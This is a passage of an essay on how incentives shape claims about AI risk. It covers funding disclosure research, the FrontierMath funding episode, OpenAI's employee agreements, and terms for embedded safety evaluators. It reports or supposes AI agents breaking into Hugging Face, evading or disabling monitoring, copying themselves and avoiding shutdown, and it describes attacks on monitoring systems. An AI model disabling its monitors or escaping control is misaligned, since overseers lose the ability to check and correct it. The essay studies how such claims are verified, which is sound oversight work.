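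His account also mentions feelings that favour alarm. In a 2023 newspaper article, he wrote that the risks were keeping him up at night, especially when he thought about his grandson. He said his apprehension had grown over the previous year as systems like ChatGPT kept improving, so he also had an outside reason to change his mind. But his account doesn't show how much of the change came from the evidence, how much came from fear, or whether his earlier calm had been the mistake.

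Bengio can draw on memories that no critic has, but because of the bias blind spot, even he may have misjudged them. His testimony gives other researchers reason to ask whether they have avoided the subject from similar motives. It does not explain why LeCun remains calm. LeCun had a similar career and the same prize to protect, but he has also given technical reasons for his view.

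## Which practices deal with incentives and keep the evidence in view?

Bengio could ask himself why he once resisted the idea that AI is dangerous, but readers cannot count on every researcher to do this or to reach the right answer. Other practices work even when people misjudge their own motives. Journals can make authors say who paid them, companies can leave employees free to speak, outsiders can run their own tests, and opponents can agree in advance on what would change their minds.

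### Saying who paid

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors recommends that every author fill in a standard disclosure form, as *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* explains. Authors use the form to disclose all support for the paper and other ties from the past three years, such as consulting fees, shares and patents. They also list unpaid positions in advocacy groups, so a researcher on the board of a campaign against superhuman AI would have to declare that role.

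NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, has had a similar rule since 2020. Authors must say who funded the work and declare related financial interests from the previous three years. They leave this disclosure out of the version reviewers read, because reviewers should not know who wrote the paper. The funder's name therefore cannot sway how reviewers judge the methods, but reviewers also have less reason to ask whether results unfavourable to a sponsor are missing.

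Disclosure forms let readers allow for interests they would otherwise not know about, but don't show how large the adjustment should be. The forms also leave out friendships, hopes of a future job and the approval of senior colleagues.

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) showed 269 American internal medicine specialists summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs. They made each trial more or less rigorous by changing features such as random assignment, blinding, number of patients and length of follow-up. They also varied at random whether the summary named a drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), or had no funding statement.

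The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones. Their odds of being more willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a rigorous trial as after a middling one. But when a drug company had funded the trial, those odds were about a third lower than when the summary named no funder, and about half what they were when the NIH had funded it. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the doctors marked down company-funded trials by similar amounts whether the trials were of high or low quality.

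This worried Kesselheim's team, who thought that a trial's credibility should depend more on its methods than on its funding, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard. Whether the doctors made a mistake depends on what they suspected. If they suspected companies of running sloppy trials, they should have applied a smaller discount to rigorous ones. But a constant discount was reasonable if they suspected companies of hiding other trials, because the rigour of this one was no evidence about that. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

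It also had a weakness that NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) mentions while defending the doctors. The participants knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosure, so some may have given the answer they thought a careful doctor should give.

Later experiments found less effect from disclosure. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence of a large effect on general practitioners' confidence. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a funding statement made no clear difference to how reliable Dutch psychiatrists thought a trial was. Psychiatrists with more scientific experience found the trial less credible, while those who received visits from drug company representatives found it more credible. Disclosure seems to have no predictable effect, so an editor who requires it cannot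 assume that readers will discount a paper by the right amount, or at all.

### Is disclosure an accusation?

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman objected to disclosure rules long before these experiments. In *Conflict of interest. The new McCarthyism in science*, Rothman (1993) compared the rules to the methods of Senator Joseph McCarthy, who damaged people's careers in the 1950s by pointing to their supposed links with communists. Rothman thought readers should judge a paper by its content. Labelling the author invites them to dismiss the work without finding anything wrong with it, which is a circumstantial ad hominem.

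The usual reply is that asking researchers to declare their interests does not accuse them of anything. *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals*, a response to a later critic of the rules, quotes the Institute of Medicine's principle that a conflict exists "whether or not a particular individual or institution is actually influenced". It also cites the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who argued in 1993 that the rules do not assume that most researchers give in to financial temptation. Disclosure differs from McCarthyism because everyone answers the same questions, while McCarthy picked out individuals and left them to prove their innocence.

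This is a good defence of the rule, but Rothman also worried about how readers use it, and the doctors in Kesselheim's study did mark down rigorous trials. Rothman's objection is strongest where the evidence makes the author's identity irrelevant, as with a mathematical proof that readers can follow, and weakest for an AI company's private safety test.

Others complain that disclosure achieves too little. An essay in The New York Review of Books calls it a "panacea" that lets scientists avoid criticism while they continue to take the money. It argues that people who take substantial payments from an industry should not sit on government committees that make decisions about that industry. Unlike disclosure, such a rule removes the incentive, but it may also exclude the people who know most. In AI safety, it might exclude most of the field, because almost anyone with access to the best models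 has some tie to a company.

### The benchmark OpenAI paid for

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored about 2%. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, though it looked like an outsider's test because the research organisation Epoch AI had built it. OpenAI had not allowed Epoch to disclose the funding until just before the o3 announcement.

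According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for a final set of 50, which Epoch was still completing and whose solutions Epoch would keep to itself. Epoch had asked for permission to name OpenAI before it launched the benchmark in November 2024. When it got permission in December, it added OpenAI to the paper but did not explain who owned the problems or who had the solutions.

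A LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to this. According to The Decoder, the post said that the more than 60 mathematicians who had helped create the problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch and later a co-founder of Mechanize, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier (Fortune, 2025). But by Epoch's own account, the contract did not stop it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and some of them might have refused to contribute had they known.

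A suspicious reader could now guess that OpenAI had trained o3 on the solutions. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not be given. If o3 did as well on those as on the rest, nobody would need to argue about OpenAI's honesty. The test would still have a gap, since OpenAI would receive the problems and could pay mathematicians to solve them.

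With earlier disclosure, readers would have known to ask who had the solutions, but the withheld problems would still have been necessary to check whether the score was sound. Epoch has promised to tell future contributors about funding and access to data before they take part.

### Who is free to speak?

A conflict of interest can also affect which former employees the public hears from. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign this agreement.

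Suppose that 100 people leave a company. Forty think it is reckless, 60 think it is careful, and all of them would like to say so. Under such an agreement, 36 of the 40 critics sign and stay quiet, and four refuse. The public hears from 60 supporters and four critics, all sincere, so only about 6% of the former employees who speak are critical, compared with 40% of everyone who left. A listener who knew about the agreement could allow for the missing critics, but the secrecy clause would keep her from finding out.

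After the report, Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the clause and told former employees it would not enforce it. In January 2026 the company published its Raising Concerns Policy, which has sections on AI safety concerns, reporting outside the company and protection from retaliation. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged it the most comprehensive policy of its kind at a leading AI company. AIWI campaigns for companies to publish such policies and had sent OpenAI comments on an earlier version.

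A good written policy does not guarantee that employees feel safe speaking up. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Fortune, 2026), Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argues that the dismissals show the danger of self-policing.

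An outsider cannot tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI has secrets to protect, and people who have lost their jobs have a reason to prefer an honourable explanation. Someone with access to the company's records could compare this case with others in which employees mishandled information unrelated to safety. If those employees kept their jobs, Balesni's explanation would become more likely.

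Whatever OpenAI's reasons for dismissing the three, remaining employees who believe that talking to an evaluator is risky will say less, and the evaluator will hear mostly from those with nothing awkward to report. To prevent this, a company could write down in advance what employees may tell evaluators and let someone outside management decide disputes.

### Who pays the evaluators, and who lets them in?

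Outside evaluators can check a claim without settling why a company made it, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with Claude Mythos Preview. But evaluators have incentives too, because they need funding and permission to study other organisations' models.

METR depends less on AI companies for money than for access to their models. On its website, METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. It relies on philanthropy, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments. But the companies give it significant free access to their models. Donors who worry about AI may prefer alarming results, and a company that dislikes a report might not invite METR back.

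One episode suggests that this second pressure is not overwhelming. In May 2026 METR reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in February, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of METR's objections was that Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models whose sample, questions and framing made the results weak evidence about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This is only one case, but a company that punished criticism would have given METR less access.

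In September 2026 Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Less than a week later, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They said evaluators should control what they write and disclose their conflicts of interest, and that AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.

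Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, did not fit this well. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two firms have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture may be large enough not to need Anthropic's fees, but it would still lose business if a damaging report drove customers away from Claude.

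Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced the arrangement with METR in October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Infobae's Spanish-language article *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require it to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

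The announcement followed some bargaining. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. It adds that Anthropic had recently become more flexible. The fear of leaks is reasonable, but to judge the danger, an evaluator may need the facts a company most wants to keep secret.

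OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Their terms differ a good deal from METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Customer data, legal advice and model architecture are off limits |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on biological and chemical weapons in one risk report | Needs approval to publish |
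| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI must clear the staff it talks to |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

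Critics said this fell well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages, which would show what employees tell each other. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such work yet, that the company expects to deepen the arrangements, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees.

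Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the evaluators' teams. The magazine also discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. A reader might reasonably check whether the article leaves out points in OpenAI's favour, but the lawsuit does not change the terms of the evaluation agreements, which anyone can read.

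Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This may be the most useful of the terms, although it gives Apollo no extra access. For example, Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI confirms it in writing or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers can then allow for the missing evidence, as they could if a drug company published how many trials it had withheld.

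Zvi Mowshowitz, who had faulted O'Neil's essay in 2017, called the agreements good news but not what Altman had promised. He notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Turning down that much money is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But OpenAI might make another offer, and a harsh report from Goodfire could make that less likely.

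Access is also of little use without enough time, and readers can learn more from a narrow test with enough time than from a broad, rushed one. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood investigated on site for six days in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they warned had much worse judgement than human researchers. By contrast, one METR employee and one from Redwood later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and found several new weaknesses.

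Even under generous terms, companies still choose their evaluators, much as drug companies picked cardiologists whose methods already suited them. Suppose ten honest evaluators use different tests, and three of the tests would miss a certain fault. A company that picks an evaluator at random has a 30% chance of missing the fault, but one that reads their earlier reports and picks the evaluator that usually finds least may miss it almost every time, though no evaluator has lied. A public body could assign evaluators instead, or several could test the same model and publish their disagreements, as the open letter recommends.

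Some evaluators also need protection from companies that might train a model to pass their tests. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google could not see the evaluator's test questions. This stops the company from preparing the model for those questions, but it does not address who chose the evaluator.

The pledges of September 2026 are voluntary, but an Illinois law, SB 315, makes some outside checks compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. The companies will still hire their own auditors. How well the audits work will depend largely on whether the state can reject a lenient auditor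 and how much the summaries leave out.

By December 2026, METR had published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report. OpenAI's programme was only weeks old, and Apollo's four months run into 2027. The Illinois audits were more than a year away. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California also sued OpenAI, alleging about 80 incidents in which the company lost control of its systems. A court can order a company to hand over documents that an invited evaluator would never see, but lawsuits are slow and usually begin after the harm.

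### Getting opponents to name their evidence

Outside tests help most when people agree on what a result would mean. In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents design a joint study of their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in 2023 and reported it the following year in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

The 22 participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a similarly drastic and lasting loss. The concerned participants were all experts in AI or related fields, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, they read and discussed each other's arguments, made forecasts, and searched for *cruxes*, which were questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change the participants' minds about the risk by 2100. One good candidate was whether an independent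 evaluator such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

Neither group moved much towards the other. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would, on average, narrow the gap by about one percentage point.

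Such an average can be small even when one answer would make a large difference. If a "yes" has a 10% chance and would narrow the gap by ten points, and a "no" would leave the gap unchanged, the average reduction is one point. Participants may therefore agree on what would change their minds while thinking it probably won't happen.

The groups were much closer on the chance that AI would lead to extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. The sceptics' middle estimate was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the disagreement over this century seems to be about how quickly things could go wrong. A critic who attributed the sceptics' calm to money, or the concerned group's alarm to status, would probably not have predicted this pattern.

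The collaboration also makes it less likely that the disagreement comes from sceptics not knowing the arguments for AI risk, which Field suggested may be true of some. These sceptics had spent weeks on the arguments and were barely more worried afterwards. The study does not rule out incentives, since people who have built a reputation on one view may be slow to give it up. But the participants wrote down what would change their minds. If a crux is resolved by 2030 and someone's estimate stays the same, others can ask about it without having to guess why the person originally believed it.

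Twenty-two people are too few to represent either side, and the cruxes are only as good as the questions the participants thought of. Participants could also protect a belief by choosing cruxes that were very unlikely to go against it. The method works best on questions that will be answered soon, but the largest disagreements about AI are about what happens later.

### Checking one safety claim

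An example shows how these practices work together. Suppose a company called Northgate announces, "Our coding agent is safe. In 10,000 test tasks, it never tried to disable its monitoring." A reader suspects that Northgate made this claim because it wants to launch the agent next month.

She should begin by stating the claim precisely. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. The conclusion in Northgate's announcement goes further than the count it reports. If the agent tried to disable its monitoring in 3 of every 10,000 tasks on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no attempts in 10,000 tasks (0.9997^10,000). So the test gives good evidence that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, that still allows for up to about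 300 attempts a day.

The reader has worked this out without knowing anything about Northgate's finances. She also reads that the company counted the attempts its monitoring system reported. This is a serious problem, because an agent that succeeded in disabling the system might not appear in the count. She cannot check the records, so she now has to consider who produced them.

She lists the incentives on every side. Northgate gains from an early launch, and its safety team holds shares, though a member who caught a serious fault might win other researchers' admiration. An outside evaluator may want Northgate to invite it back. A nonprofit that calls the agent dangerous may attract donations, and a rival company would benefit from a delay. The reader has publicly criticised Northgate and would enjoy being right.

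Each incentive gives her something to ask about, though none of this shows whether the agent is safe. Because Northgate wants to launch, she needs to know whether it ran other tests and left them out. If an evaluator was involved, she needs to know whether Northgate could have stopped it from publishing. If the nonprofit has published an example of the agent misbehaving, she needs to know how many attempts it took to get it.

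She then works out what evidence would make these incentives irrelevant. She lists a complete record of the test runs, including any that Northgate abandoned, and a test of the monitoring system. For the test, outsiders could instruct the agent to attack the monitoring system 200 times and count how many attacks the system reports. If it reports 120, it catches 60%, and the original result of 3 attempts in 10,000 tasks is compatible with a rate of about 5 in 10,000 (3 divided by 0.6). This assumes that the system is equally good at catching attacks the agent makes without instructions, so the outsiders should also look for other kinds of attack.

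Finally, she asks for the evidence, and does not mention anyone's motives:

> "Please publish the number of test runs on every version of the agent, with the results of each, and let an evaluator of your choice and one of ours test the monitoring system. Both should be free to publish what they find, and to say what you asked them to leave out."

Northgate may refuse for good reasons, since records of successful attacks could help criminals. Suppose 60% of companies with sound results and 90% of companies with unsound results would refuse such a request. If the reader thought there was a 20% chance that the result was unsound, a refusal should raise her estimate to only 27%. She could then ask for less, such as an evaluator who reads the records in private and publishes only the totals.

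If Northgate agrees, she may learn that the 10,000 tasks were the only test it ran, or that they came after three earlier sets in which the agent did attack the monitoring system. She should ask the nonprofit for its records too, because misbehaviour that appeared in 3 of 10 attempts is far more worrying than misbehaviour that appeared once in 50,000.
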